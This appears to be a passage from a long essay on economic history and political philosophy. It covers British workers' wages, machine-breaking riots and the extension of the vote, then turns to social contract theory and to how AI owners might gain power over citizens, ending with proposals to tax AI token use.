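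Allen thinks the same process caused both the pause and the recovery. Inventions such as mechanical spinning and the steam engine made it profitable to build mills, machines and towns, and this demand for capital pushed the rate of profit from about 10% to over 20%. Property owners did most of the saving, so investment could grow only if their incomes did. Their profits rose from about 20% of national income to over 40%, while labour's share fell from about 60% to about 50%. By the middle of the century, there was enough capital to meet the needs of the new technology, and wages began to rise with output.

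Economists still disagree about how much output and real wages grew during the Industrial Revolution. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, calculates that output per worker rose by about 38% between 1780 and 1840, less than Allen thought. He also compares several estimates of real earnings, the most optimistic of which is by the economic historian Gregory Clark. Humphries and Weisdorf (2018), in *Unreal wages?*, reach a figure in between by using the pay of workers hired by the year.

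| Estimate | Growth in real earnings, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| The figure Allen reports | 12% |
| The same pay with Allen's own price index | 18% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Clark | 46.5% |

Wages hardly stalled by Clark's figures. Allen replies that Clark's price index is in some respects worse than the older one, and that wages stall for a time even with his index. Humphries and Weisdorf's figure needs a different caution. By comparing yearly with daily pay, they estimate that the working year lengthened from under 150 days in the Middle Ages to well over 300 during the Industrial Revolution, so some of the growth in yearly income over those centuries was pay for extra days of work.

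Crafts also disputes that owners gained at workers' expense. The prices of what workers bought moved differently from the prices of what their employers sold. Suppose a mill worker's pay and the price of bread stay the same while the price of cloth halves. The worker spends most of his pay on food, so he is only slightly better off, but the mill owner must now sell twice as much cloth to pay him. When Crafts measures wages against the prices of everything the country produced, labour's share of income rises slightly, from about 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860. Profits gained at the expense of landowners' rents.

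Crafts's method is the right way to measure labour's share, so the Industrial Revolution is weaker evidence that new technology moves income from workers to owners than people often suppose. But Allen's measure is more relevant to a family trying to buy food, and on most estimates such families' living standards rose slowly for two generations. Crafts adds that this was quite good for the time, because in earlier centuries such fast population growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter.

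Averages also hide what happened to workers replaced by machines. Handloom weavers' weekly pay fell by more than half between 1805 and the 1830s. Many of the new jobs were in unhealthy places. The Bank of England's 2018 slides, *How does technological progress impact work*, put life expectancy at birth in large towns at 32.5 years in the 1810s and 33 in the 1860s, while in the countryside it rose from about 43 to 46.5. Manchester's population grew almost fivefold over the same period.

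### Luddites and threshing machines

In 1811, knitters near Nottingham began breaking into workshops at night and smashing the knitting frames of employers who had cut their pay. They signed threatening letters in the name of Ned Ludd, who probably never existed. They objected to employers who used wide frames and untrained workers to make cheap stockings that soon fell apart. Knitters had used frames for two centuries and did not oppose machinery in general. In Yorkshire, though, the croppers, who trimmed woollen cloth by hand, attacked machines that could do their whole job.

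The historian Eric Hobsbawm called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot" in *The Machine Breakers* (1952). Workers who couldn't legally strike could still make a pay cut expensive for employers by destroying machines, and some of the knitters won better rates for a while. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties, and in 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. The authorities in York hanged 17 men in January 1813. The croppers' trade largely disappeared within a generation.

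Threshing (beating grain loose from its husks) provided up to half of a farm worker's winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine let each worker do about five times as much. In August 1830, workers in Kent began destroying the machines and burning farm buildings, often after sending letters signed "Captain Swing". More than 3,000 riots followed across 45 counties.

Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether the machines had caused the riots. They searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned threshing machines, added machines listed in farming surveys, and matched these to riots in 9,674 parishes. At least one riot occurred in 13.6% of parishes with no recorded machine and in 26.1% of parishes that had one. After they allowed for population density and other differences, each extra machine was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 more riots,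 compared with an average of 0.31 riots per parish.

This comparison could understate the effect, because farmers who feared riots may have avoided buying machines. Caprettini and Voth therefore estimated the effect from differences in soil. Early machines could profitably thresh only wheat, and soil type affects how much wheat a parish grows. Parishes entirely on heavy clay had on average 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than parishes with no heavy clay. If soil affected riots only through the number of machines, each machine caused about 6.4 riots (0.218 ÷ 0.034).

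That number is too high to take literally. The records contain only about 600 machines, yet rioters attacked 514 in the second half of 1830 alone. Many machines must be missing from the records, so each recorded one probably stands for several. Soil could also have affected riots in other ways, for example if workers in wheat-growing parishes were poorer to begin with. There is good evidence that machines led to riots, but not of how many riots each machine caused.

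Parishes near manufacturing towns had fewer riots, which suggests that workers were less likely to riot when they could find other jobs. Machines led to more rioting in parishes where landowners had enclosed the common land, leaving workers with little to live on except wages.

The rioters may have succeeded in slowing the spread of new technology. An earlier version of the study, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that technology adoption and the number of patents grew more slowly for decades in the areas that rioted. The published version's summary leaves this out, so it is best to treat it as uncertain. But the punishment was severe. Courts passed 252 death sentences, though the authorities carried out only 19, and nearly 500 people went to Australia as convicts.

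### How workers got the vote

Two years after the riots, Parliament passed the Great Reform Act. It took seats from nearly empty boroughs, gave them to growing industrial cities and counties, and extended the vote to more men with property. The electorate grew from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%, but farm labourers still couldn't vote.

Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that elites share power to avert a revolution fits the timing. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, tested it with the election of spring 1831, which was in effect a referendum on reform. The Whigs and Radicals supported reform, which the Tories mostly opposed. Aidt and Franck counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies and asked whether places with more riots moved towards the Whigs and Radicals.

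Voters moved towards reform where there had been more riots. In Aidt and Franck's most cautious estimates, the riots explain about half of the rise in the reformers' share of seats since the election of 1830. Riots spread outwards along the roads from Kent, so they also used each constituency's travel time from the village of the first riots to predict how many riots it would have. The effect on the vote estimated this way was large enough to explain the whole rise. The riots of 1830–31 did not predict how the same places had voted in 1830, before most of the riots, which makes it less likely that rioters lived in places that already favoured reform.

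Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that threats of revolution also led to democratic reforms in other European countries and in Africa.

In *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004), Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argue instead that many members of the elite gained from reform because it changed what politicians had to offer. Suppose only 100 landowners can vote, and the government has a budget of 100. A party can win by promising the whole budget to 51 of them, who get almost 2 each. Those 51 prefer this to clean water for everybody, which would cost the same and be worth 1.5 to each landowner. But no landowner knows in advance whether he will be one of the 51, and on average each gets only 1, less than the clean water would be worth to him.

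If 1,000 people can vote, a party needs 501 votes and can offer those voters only about 0.2 each. It does better by promising clean water, which is worth 1.5 to every landowner. The landowners should therefore want more voters even if nobody is threatening them. Lizzeri and Persico argue that landowners gained more from a wider vote as British towns filled up and needed sewers and clean water. Local governments later spent much more on both.

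The House of Commons first voted on the reform bill in March 1831 and approved it by 302 votes to 301. Aidt and Franck (2019), in *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?*, found that peaceful campaigning played an important role in this vote and that some members supported reform because their counties would gain seats. Violent unrest in towns had some influence on members, but rural unrest did not. This is compatible with the result on the 1831 election, because the rural riots could have frightened voters in market towns without changing the minds of men already in Parliament.

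Fear probably helped the 1832 Act pass, since the House of Lords gave way only after unrest in the industrial towns that May. But fear doesn't explain the whole history. The Chartists, a mass movement of working people, collected millions of signatures between 1838 and 1848 demanding the vote for all men, but got nothing at the time. The reform of 1867 owed a lot to competition between the parties.

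The two theories predict different outcomes if AI weakens the threat of revolt. If elites shared power only out of fear, they would have little reason to keep sharing it. If they shared it because voters make governments provide things everyone needs, they might still benefit from wide voting rights, though less so if the rich stopped using public services. Carvalho expects some public goods, including scientific research, could become private services for a small elite.

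### How long the new settlement took

Laws that gave workers a secure position arrived slowly:

| Year | Change in Britain |
|---|---|
| 1824 | Parliament lifts the ban on unions, though strikers can still face prosecution |
| 1847 | The law limits women and young people in textile mills to ten hours a day |
| 1867 | Many working men in towns get the vote |
| 1871–75 | Unions get legal protection, including for peaceful picketing |
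| 1880 | School becomes compulsory |
| 1884 | Most farm labourers who head a household get the vote |
| 1908–11 | The state introduces old-age pensions and some health and unemployment insurance |
| 1918 | All men over 21 and most women over 30 get the vote |
| 1928 | Women get the vote on the same terms as men |

A farm labourer who was 20 during the Swing riots would have been 74 when Parliament gave him the vote. In the meantime, some laws made things worse for workers. In 1834, the newly reformed Parliament tried to stop giving poor relief to healthy adults unless they entered a workhouse. That year, a court also sentenced six farm labourers from Tolpuddle in Dorset to transportation to Australia, officially for swearing a secret oath when they formed a union.

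While workers waited for these laws, the shift from farming to industry gave them new leverage. Carvalho cites estimates that the share of British men who worked in farming fell from 61% in 1700 to 29% in 1840, while the share in industry rose from 18.5% to 47%. Hundreds of people in one mill could organise more easily than labourers scattered across farms, and a strike left expensive machines idle.

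Employers also came to need workers who could read and calculate. Oded Galor and Omer Moav argue in *Das Human-Kapital* (2006) that this need led industrialists to support public schools. Their evidence is that members of Parliament from areas with more skill-intensive industries were more likely to vote for the 1902 education reform. Carvalho puts more weight on fear, arguing that rich countries built welfare states to prevent socialist revolution.

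### Being needed without being free

The history of British workers suggests that useful people eventually get rights, but other societies treated useful people very differently. The Black Death reached England in 1348 and killed almost half of Britain's population. The shortage of workers should have forced landlords to offer better terms. Humphries and Weisdorf find that labour's share of income rose markedly, although they think older studies exaggerate how much workers' yearly incomes grew.

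English landlords first tried to control workers by law. The Statute of Labourers of 1351 required workers to accept the wages they had received before the plague and restricted their freedom to leave an employer. It was hard to enforce because a landlord short of workers had good reason to hire his neighbour's runaways. Serfdom, under which peasants owed work to a lord and couldn't leave without his permission, had nearly vanished from England by about 1500.

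In much of Europe east of the Elbe, serfdom became harsher over the following centuries. Russia's law code of 1649 bound peasants to their lords permanently, and Russian serfdom lasted until 1861. The economist Evsey Domar explained in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970) why scarce labour can lead to less freedom. If land is plentiful and peasants are free, they can farm for themselves, so a landowner has to pay them nearly everything they produce to get them to work for him. He therefore gains a lot by forcing them to stay.

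When workers are scarce, they can bargain for more, but employers also have a stronger reason to coerce them, so the result depends on which side can enforce its demands. Robert Brenner argued in *Agrarian Class Structure and Economic Development in Pre-Industrial Europe* (1976) that western peasants had stronger village communities, which helped them resist their lords together. Eastern Europe also had fewer large towns for runaways to reach. Other differences complicate the comparison. The plague may have killed fewer people in parts of the east, and serfdom there hardened mainly after 1450, when lords were also earning more from selling grain abroad.

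The cotton gin is a clearer case, because it increased the demand for labour and the workers ended up worse off. A person picking out the seeds by hand could clean only about a pound of American short-fibre cotton a day. The gin that Eli Whitney patented in 1794 could clean about fifty. Cotton then became profitable across much of the American South, but people still had to plant and pick it.

Planters used enslaved people for this work. The enslaved population of the United States grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to almost 4 million in 1860. Owners and traders forced about a million enslaved people to move to the new cotton lands, often separating them from their families. Southern states made it harder to free enslaved people, and several banned teaching them to read. The price of an enslaved worker rose, which made owners richer and made it harder for enslaved people to buy their freedom.

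Grain may have had a similar effect much earlier. Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Luigi Pascali argue in *The Origin of the State* (2022) that the rise of the first states depended on how easily rulers could take food, whereas the usual explanation is that farming produced enough surplus to feed rulers and soldiers. Wheat and barley ripen at a known time, and farmers have to harvest and store them, so a tax collector can see the crop and carry it away. Cassava can stay in the ground for a long time and rots within days of harvest, so a ruler who wants it has to dig it up and eat it quickly.

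Mayshar and colleagues compared societies around the world and found more complex political hierarchies where the land favoured cereals over roots and tubers. Higher land productivity alone had no such effect. They found a similar pattern using the exchange of crops between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492, which changed what farmers could grow. The Incas, who lived largely on potatoes in the highlands, are only a partial exception because they freeze-dried their potatoes to keep for years.

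Early farmers were useful to their rulers, but what they produced was so easy to seize that rulers could take it without the farmers' agreement. Data centres are a bit like granaries, since they are easy to find and hard to move. That makes them easier to tax, but anyone who seized the state would also get the machines' output without having to keep a population of farmers alive.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

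In most of these cases, workers did better when they could leave. English serfs could find other landlords after the plague, and farm workers near factory towns had less need to riot. In *Three Pathways to Distributed Power in the AI Economy*, Prewitt (2025) argues that people tend to lose bargaining power only temporarily after a technological breakthrough. They regain it when the technology becomes cheap, when governments restrict its owners, or when workers organise. The short essay gives little evidence, but in Britain the government did restrict owners and workers did organise.

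British workers who organised had leverage because the mills couldn't run without them. Prewitt thinks AI will make people more interchangeable without replacing them. Unions could recover their strength as they did before only if that happens.

The most important difference is that employers eventually needed displaced British workers, or at least their children, for other jobs. A threshing machine could thresh grain but couldn't spin cotton, drive a train or keep accounts. Carvalho argues that workers replaced by machines in heavy physical work could move into jobs that required more thinking, where humans had no competition. If an AI system could learn a new job as fast as a person, it could compete for that job too. Allen's explanation of why wages recovered also assumes that new machines need people to run them.

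Railways at first increased the demand for horses, because goods had to travel to and from the stations. For decades, anyone judging by the railways would have expected horses to stay useful. Lorries and tractors then took over their work, and horses had no other work to move to. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from over 25 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. People have an important advantage over horses because they can own property and vote.

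Today's citizens also start with rights that British labourers lacked in 1830, including the vote, which they could have used to oppose threshing machines or support unemployment pay. A modern government can respond to mass unemployment within months, as many did during the Covid pandemic, so Britain's delay of about a century need not be repeated with AI. But British workers won their rights while they were becoming more useful to employers, and people today might have to defend theirs as advanced AI reduces employers' need for them.

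Carvalho therefore thinks the closest precedent for the worst case may be what colonisation did to indigenous societies. Colonial governments took land and children, and suppressed religious rituals, hunting and traditional political institutions. Many communities could no longer live in their old way and struggled to join the new economy. Children grew up with fewer adults to learn from, and addiction and other problems spread.

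Carvalho suggests that AI could damage people's abilities in a similar way. If AI discourages some young people from learning to program, their friends and younger siblings have fewer people to learn from, and employers have more reason to use AI, which may discourage still more people from learning. This depends on people's skills declining faster than new uses for them appear, and Carvalho presents it as a possibility, not a prediction. He also cites studies finding that AI currently makes programmers and customer-service workers more productive.

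Colonisation was far worse than losing a job to a machine, because colonisers used armed force and brought diseases that killed a large part of many indigenous populations. The comparison is more useful for thinking about what happens when a powerful group wants the resources people live on but not the people themselves. The historian Patrick Wolfe, whom Carvalho cites, argued in *Settler Colonialism and the Elimination of the Native* (2006) that settlers mainly wanted land, so the people already living there were in the way.

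In the early nineteenth century, the Cherokee in the American South ran farms, published a newspaper in their own language and adopted a written constitution. Georgia wanted their land. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but President Andrew Jackson's government didn't enforce the ruling. In 1838, soldiers forced about 16,000 Cherokee to leave for what is now Oklahoma, and perhaps 4,000 died. White settlers took the land, and some of them brought enslaved people to grow cotton on it.

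## Whether a social contract can hold between very unequal parties

The Cherokee won their case in the Supreme Court but still lost their land. Philosophers in the contract tradition disagree about what justice requires when one party is so much weaker than the other. Some think that people who can neither help nor harm the powerful fall outside justice altogether, while others think such people have the same claims as everyone else. If AI took away most of citizens' leverage, whether they still had a social contract to appeal to would depend on which view is right.

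### Equality as a premise

Hobbes started from the premise that even the weakest can kill the strongest, which gives everyone a reason to trade some freedom for peace. By the same reasoning, someone nobody could threaten would have no reason to give anything up. Hobbes considered this case in a later chapter of *Leviathan*, *Of the Kingdome of God by Nature*, where he argued that people set up rulers by consent because none of them could take command by force. A man of "Power Irresistible" could have ruled everyone as he saw fit, without any agreement. Hobbes used this idea to explain God's authority, and he didn't think any human being had such power. An owner whose machines guarded him day and night and detected plots early would be closer to having it than any king has been.

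Hume thought that the first rulers must have had people's consent, because one man's strength could never subdue a large number of people. Later rulers had armies, but those also depended on opinion. A sultan, for example, needed his mamluk soldiers to be willing to fight for him. An army of reliable machines would fight for its owner regardless of what anyone thought of him.

Hume took the argument further in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He claimed that rules of property and fairness exist only because they are useful, and that they are useful only in certain conditions. For example, survivors of a shipwreck may grab whatever keeps them afloat, no matter who owns it, and if everybody had more than they could want, nobody would bother with property.

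Hume then imagined rational creatures living among humans, so weak in body and mind that they could never make us feel their resentment. He thought humanity would require us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us. They would keep their possessions only as long as we allowed it. In *Hume on Resentment*, the philosopher Annette Baier takes him to mean that true society exists only among rough equals, whose interests shape the conventions that create rights. The weaker creatures can obey and feel resentment, but those conventions are not made by them or for them.

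Hume's own examples show that the weaker party can't rely on gentle treatment. He wrote that Europeans imagined they were this far above the people of the Americas, and abandoned both justice and humanity in dealing with them. His remarks about women are more hopeful. Men acting together had enough force to keep women in subjection, and in many countries they did, but Hume thought women could usually break up the men's alliance by winning over individual men. He put this down partly to women's charms, a dated explanation. Still, the powerful are rarely united, and many of them care about particular people who have no power, and the owners of AI systems will likewise have sisters, friends and old teachers who own none.

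Great wealth would not make justice unnecessary if only a few people owned it. Hume thought justice would be unnecessary in a world of plenty because anyone who lost a thing could easily get another. If a few people owned the machines that produced the plenty, everyone else would be more like the creatures Hume describes as too weak to resist.

### A bargain over 100 units

A theory of bargaining that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950 can be used to calculate how losing leverage changes the terms of a deal. Suppose two parties can produce 100 units if they cooperate. If they can't agree, each gets its fallback, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the "no agreement position". Nash proved that only one division satisfies a few plausible conditions, such as wasting nothing and treating identical parties identically. That division maximises the product of the two parties'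 gains over their fallbacks.

If the stronger party has a fallback of *a* and the weaker has *b*, and the stronger takes *x*, this product is (*x* − *a*)(100 − *x* − *b*). It is largest when *x* = (100 + *a* − *b*)/2, which gives each party its fallback plus half of what their cooperation adds:

| Situation | Fallbacks (stronger, weaker) | Added by cooperation | Final split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal parties | 20, 20 | 60 | 50, 50 |
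| The stronger needs little help | 80, 0 | 20 | 90, 10 |
| The stronger destroys the weaker's fallback | 20, 0 | 80 | 60, 40 |
| The stronger needs no help | 100, 0 | 0 | 100, 0 |

In the second row, an owner could produce 80 units with machines alone, so a worker's cooperation adds only 20, and the worker gets half of that, or 10. A richer economy wouldn't necessarily help the worker. If the total rose to 1,000 and the owner could produce 980 alone, the worker would still get 10. The last row shows Hume's case of the weak creatures, who have nothing to offer and no way to cause trouble.

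In the third row, the stronger party uses coercion. It produces nothing extra, but it gets 10 units more than in the first row because it has ruined the weaker party's alternative. A landowner could do this by fencing off the common land where a labourer used to keep a cow.

### Gauthier's attempt to exclude coercion

In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) tried to derive morality from bargains like these. In his theory, a form of contractarianism, moral rules are those that rational people would accept because each of them does better by cooperating. His formula for dividing the gains differs from Nash's but gives the same splits in this simple example. What each person brings to the bargain therefore matters a great deal. Lehning points out in *Right Constraints?* that any unfairness in the starting position is likely to carry over into the outcome.

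For this reason, Gauthier argued that fallbacks must be corrected before the bargaining begins, by removing whatever a party gained by making others worse off. He called this condition the proviso, and traced it to Locke's demand that people who claim land leave "enough, and as good" for others. In the third row of the table, the stronger party would have to bargain as if the weaker still had 20, which brings the split back to 50 and 50. Gauthier rejected the starting points that two economists had used. James Buchanan had started from what people would hold if everybody grabbed and defended what they could, and John Harsanyi from the "threat point", where each side does its worst to the other.

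The proviso helps less with the second row, where the stronger party may have done nothing wrong. For example, an illustrator's customers might leave her for an AI image generator. If the developer trained the model on her drawings without paying, she could reasonably claim that it broke the proviso, because it gained by using her work and left her worse off than if it had never existed. If the developer used only drawings it had paid for, she would lose just as much, but Gauthier would probably treat her loss as ordinary competition. His theory therefore gives little protection to people whose work is no longer needed.

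It is also unclear why a powerful party should accept the proviso. Gauthier tells a story about masters who free their slaves on condition that they keep serving, which saves the masters the cost of guards and whips. Both sides are better off than under slavery, but once the guards are gone, the former slaves have no reason to keep serving. Gauthier concludes that people won't willingly keep a bargain that rests on past coercion, so anyone who wants willing cooperation has to start from fairer terms.

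This is a good argument as long as coercion is expensive and willing workers do better work. It would be much weaker for an owner with cheap machine guards, and it gives no reason to an owner who doesn't want anybody's work. Gauthier accepted a similar consequence, writing that animals and people with severe disabilities from birth fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. Most readers will conclude that such a morality leaves something out.

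### Choosing without knowing one's strength

John Rawls thought that a theory of justice shouldn't start from bargaining strength. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he denied that dividing things according to people's power to threaten one another is a conception of justice. Behind his veil of ignorance, people choose principles without knowing whether they own a data centre or work as a cleaner in one, so neither side can get better terms by threatening to walk away.

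Rawls argued that the choosers would first secure equal basic liberties, including the vote. They would then allow economic inequalities only if these made the worst-off group as well off as possible, since any chooser might turn out to belong to it. For example, they would pick rules that give each owner 120 units and everyone else 60 over rules that give each owner 300 and everyone else 20.

Harsanyi objected that a rational chooser would look at the average outcome as well as the worst. If half the population were owners, the average would be 90 units under the first set of rules and 160 under the second, so a chooser who cared only about average units would prefer the second. (Harsanyi himself averaged well-being, which rises more slowly than wealth.) But the dispute matters less when very few people are owners. If one person in a hundred is an owner, the averages are 60.6 and 22.8, and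 the first set is better by either measure. The second set would have the higher average only if each owner received more than 4,080 units. A chooser therefore doesn't need Rawls's extreme caution to reject rules that enrich a tiny group at nearly everyone else's expense.

Martha Nussbaum, in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), objected that Rawls had kept two assumptions from the older social contract tradition. Like Hume, he supposed that the members of a society are similar enough in their powers that none of them can dominate the rest. He also described society as a cooperative venture for mutual advantage, whose members can contribute to it throughout their lives. People with severe mental disabilities don't fit this description, and Rawls left their claims for later. Nussbaum thought a theory of justice should include them from the start. She proposed that human dignity entitles every person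 to a minimum level of certain capabilities, such as bodily health, education and political participation, whether or not they can offer anything in return.

Her objection could apply to far more people if AI did most of the work. If machines were better than a healthy accountant at producing everything she could produce, she would no longer be a contributor in the economic sense. Defenders of Rawls such as Samuel Freeman reply that he was concerned with reciprocity among people who can follow fair rules, rather than trade between productive workers. On this reading, the accountant still counts because she can obey laws, sit on juries and raise children.

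The reply seems right about redundant workers but doesn't help everyone Nussbaum had in mind. Rawls's other assumption, that no one can dominate the rest, could also still fail. If a few people could dominate, the society would no longer meet the conditions that he thought made justice possible and necessary. Nussbaum's theory avoids this problem because she bases people's claims on their dignity, not their situation.

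### When the powerful need not listen

Even if Nussbaum is right, an owner who needs nobody can ignore her argument. But powerful people have sometimes made sacrifices for moral reasons to help people who had little leverage over them. Britain banned its own slave trade in 1807 and then spent decades using its navy to suppress other countries' slave trade, although the enslaved people had no votes in Parliament and no wages to withhold. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999) that the campaign cost Britain nearly 2% of its national income a year for sixty years.

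Enslaved people did have some power, since they could revolt, as they did in Saint-Domingue in 1791 and Jamaica in 1831. But when Parliament decided in 1833 to free the enslaved people in most of Britain's colonies, it still favored the owners, setting aside £20 million to compensate them and nothing for the people they had enslaved. Much of the pressure for abolition came from British people who signed petitions, boycotted sugar and, in some cases, voted. The moral case against slavery worked largely because it persuaded these people to use their leverage on behalf of the enslaved.

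A social contract might not hold if only the owners of AI systems had any leverage. Everybody else would then depend on the owners' consciences. Humans already have this kind of power over farm animals, as Hume noted. Many countries have laws against cruelty to them, yet people kill more than 80 billion land animals for food each year. The comparison is imperfect because many people think animals have weaker claims than humans. But it suggests compassion is least reliable when acting on it means giving up something people enjoy every day.

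A moral claim can achieve more while citizens still have leverage. They can use their votes to turn it into law, and soldiers and officials can refuse to serve someone who breaks that law. The law might survive even after citizens lose their leverage, because powerful people also want courts to protect them from one another. But the powerful could keep the courts while limiting who may bring a case.

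### Whether using a service counts as agreement

A powerful company or government may argue that people have already agreed to its terms. Locke gave the best-known version of this argument in the *Second Treatise of Government*. He held that anyone who owns or uses any part of a government's territory tacitly consents to its laws, even if he only lodges there for a week or travels on the highway. In his view, this consent lasts only as long as the ownership or use, so a man who sells his land is free to join another state. Tacit consent also does not make him a member of the society, which requires an express promise.

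Hume's example of a man carried aboard a ship asleep rests on a general test, that staying in a country counts as consent only if a person thinks he has a choice about whether to obey. Most people believe they owe obedience from birth, so they have never made such a choice, and some rulers have made leaving a crime. The truest case of tacit consent Hume could find was a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws.

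A student who compares three AI assistants and subscribes to one is like Hume's foreigner. A man who can claim his disability benefit only through one company's assistant is more like the labourer on the ship, because he would click "I agree" whatever the terms were. Even people who could easily refuse often don't know what they are accepting. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join a made-up social network. Its terms required them to hand over their first-born child as payment, and 98% missed this.

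Using a service that people can't avoid is weak evidence of agreement. It shows only that they would rather have the service than go without. Even by Locke's more generous standard, tacit consent ends when a person stops using the service, so a company couldn't use it to justify keeping a former user's records forever.

Hobbes would have been less troubled by the lack of choice. In *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*, he argued that a defeated man who promises obedience in return for his life has to keep his promise. He reasoned that people also set up governments out of fear, in that case of one another, so if fear cancelled promises, nobody would owe obedience to any state. But Hobbes did require an exchange. The duty begins only when the victor spares the man's life and trusts him with his bodily freedom in return for service. A captive still in chains owes his captor nothing and may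 justly kill him to escape. A victor who had no use for servants would have little reason to offer this exchange.

Hume thought that the duty to obey a government didn't depend on a promise. People should obey because society couldn't survive without government, and they should keep their promises for much the same reason, so basing the first duty on the second adds nothing. If we apply this argument to an AI company that runs essential services, we should judge the company's power by whether society needs somebody to have it and whether that should be this company, not by whether users clicked to accept its terms.

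Hume's answer to who should rule is less satisfying. He gave great weight to long possession of power, and observed that people come to see a family of usurpers as their lawful rulers once enough time has passed. By that standard, the owners of AI systems could gain a right to rule just by holding power until people accepted it.

### Living at someone else's mercy

In *Republicanism* (1997), the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit argued that one person dominates another if he can interfere in the other's choices at will, whether or not he ever does. A slave whose master never whips him is still unfree, because he has to keep the master's goodwill. By this standard, if the owners of computing and data paid everybody a comfortable basic income but could stop paying at will, the recipients would be unfree even if the owners never threatened to stop. They might avoid criticising the owners, even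 if no critic had ever been punished.

Matthew Kramer objected with the example of a gentle giant who lives near a village. The giant could easily enslave the villagers, but he doesn't want to and almost certainly never will. Kramer thought freedom depends on how likely interference is, so the villagers lose very little of it.

The disagreement may be smaller in practice. If the owners had a 1% chance of stopping the payments each year, the chance of their stopping within thirty years would be about 26% (1 − 0.99³⁰). Owners also die and leave their property to children who may be less kind. Someone who cares only about probabilities should therefore worry about depending on goodwill for a lifetime. Pettit is still right that something is missing even when the risk is tiny, because the villagers have no say in whether it grows.

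A legal right to the income would remove this domination if a court could enforce it against the owners, but not if enforcement depended on the owners' own police. Pettit also thought that citizens must share control of the state that protects them, since otherwise the state itself would dominate them. So non-domination requires citizens to keep some leverage, however high their income.

Elizabeth Anderson found the same problem in ordinary jobs. In *Private Government* (2017), she argued that government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish them for disobeying. It is private when those who take the orders have no say in how their superiors use this power. She thought most American workplaces fit this description. In one of her examples, Apple made its shop workers wait up to half an hour a day, unpaid, to have their bags searched.

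Elizabeth Anderson argued that defending employers' power on the grounds that workers can quit is like denying that Mussolini was a dictator because Italians could emigrate. Her comparison is a bit unfair, since changing jobs is usually much easier than changing countries, and an employer who needs staff has a reason to keep them happy. But quitting would protect workers less if AI left fewer jobs to move to. People without jobs wouldn't have to follow an employer's orders, but they could still live under the rules of whoever paid their income or ran the services they needed.

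The philosopher Seth Lazar applies similar ideas to the power that companies and governments exercise through AI. *Power and AI* (2022) argues that justifying such power means showing what it is for, how its holders use it, and why they are the right people to have it. An AI assistant that hides fraudulent adverts from its users serves a good purpose, but it could still fail the other two tests if the company wrote the rules in private, gave honest advertisers no way to appeal, and controlled what most of the country saw. The Australian government had the authority to recover overpaid benefits, but its Robodebt scheme used a faulty calculation and left people to prove that they owed nothing.

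Lazar's tests would be too strict if applied to every private choice. A newspaper editor doesn't owe each rejected writer a hearing, partly because there are other newspapers. The case for the tests is much stronger when people can't avoid the system, which is also when their use of it is the weakest evidence that they agree to it.

Lazar adds in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024) that those who govern through AI owe explanations to all citizens, as well as to the person a decision affects. If a lender uses a model to reject a woman's loan application, she may want to know what to change in her next one. Her fellow citizens need to know whether the lender had good reasons and followed the rules so that they can hold it to account. If the lender can't find out why the model rejected her, it could not meet this duty just by showing that the model is right more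 often than its human staff were.

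## Proposals for new terms between citizens and the owners of AI

People have proposed many ways to improve citizens' terms with the owners of AI, from monthly payments to limits on police use of AI. Most would help while they lasted. Making them last is harder, because a government or an AI company might be able to take them back later, when citizens might have little left to bargain with.

### Taxing AI use

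Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers usually charge businesses by the token. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue for a tax on these charges. With a 10% token tax, a provider that billed a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents. The customer's country would collect the tax, so Greece could tax what customers in Greece spend on a model that runs in Virginia.

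An AI company could evade a tax on tokens by reporting fewer than it sold. Irwin and colleagues want the cloud companies that run the models to check the count, since they already record how much computing each customer uses. If a cloud company couldn't verify the count, it would apply the average for that type of model, much as Norway taxes oil at standard prices. As a last resort, auditors would look inside the model. Irwin and colleagues admit that nobody has yet made the first two methods reliable, so for now the tax would need audits, which expose trade secrets. A firm that ran an open-weight model on its own chips would have no cloud company to check its count, and Google, which runs its own cloud, would often be checking itself.

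The tax would also miss much of the automation that worries people. To avoid discouraging investment, Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumers, such as a student who pays for a chatbot to help with her essay, and exempt AI that one business sells to another. A bank that replaced its bookkeepers with AI would therefore pay no tax on it, and would have as much reason to replace them as before.

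Three House Democrats introduced a broader tax in the summer of 2026. Major AI companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever was greater (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). The rates would rise automatically if unemployment went above 5%. The money would go to a new agency that creates jobs to offset layoffs (Common Dreams, *'As Toxic as AIPAC'*). The automatic increase is a good feature because Congress wouldn't have to agree to raise the rates during a crisis, but a later Congress could still repeal it.

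Other Democrats want to tax data centres' energy use, digital advertising or AI companies' excess profits, and Bill Gates supports taxing AI and robots. Infostart's *AI- és robotadót szorgalmaznak* (2026) surveys the proposals. The White House opposes such taxes, and none had become law by November 2026. The United States has also threatened tariffs against governments that tax its digital companies, which is a further obstacle for smaller countries. Irwin and colleagues suggest that several countries introduce a token tax together, so that they are harder to punish.

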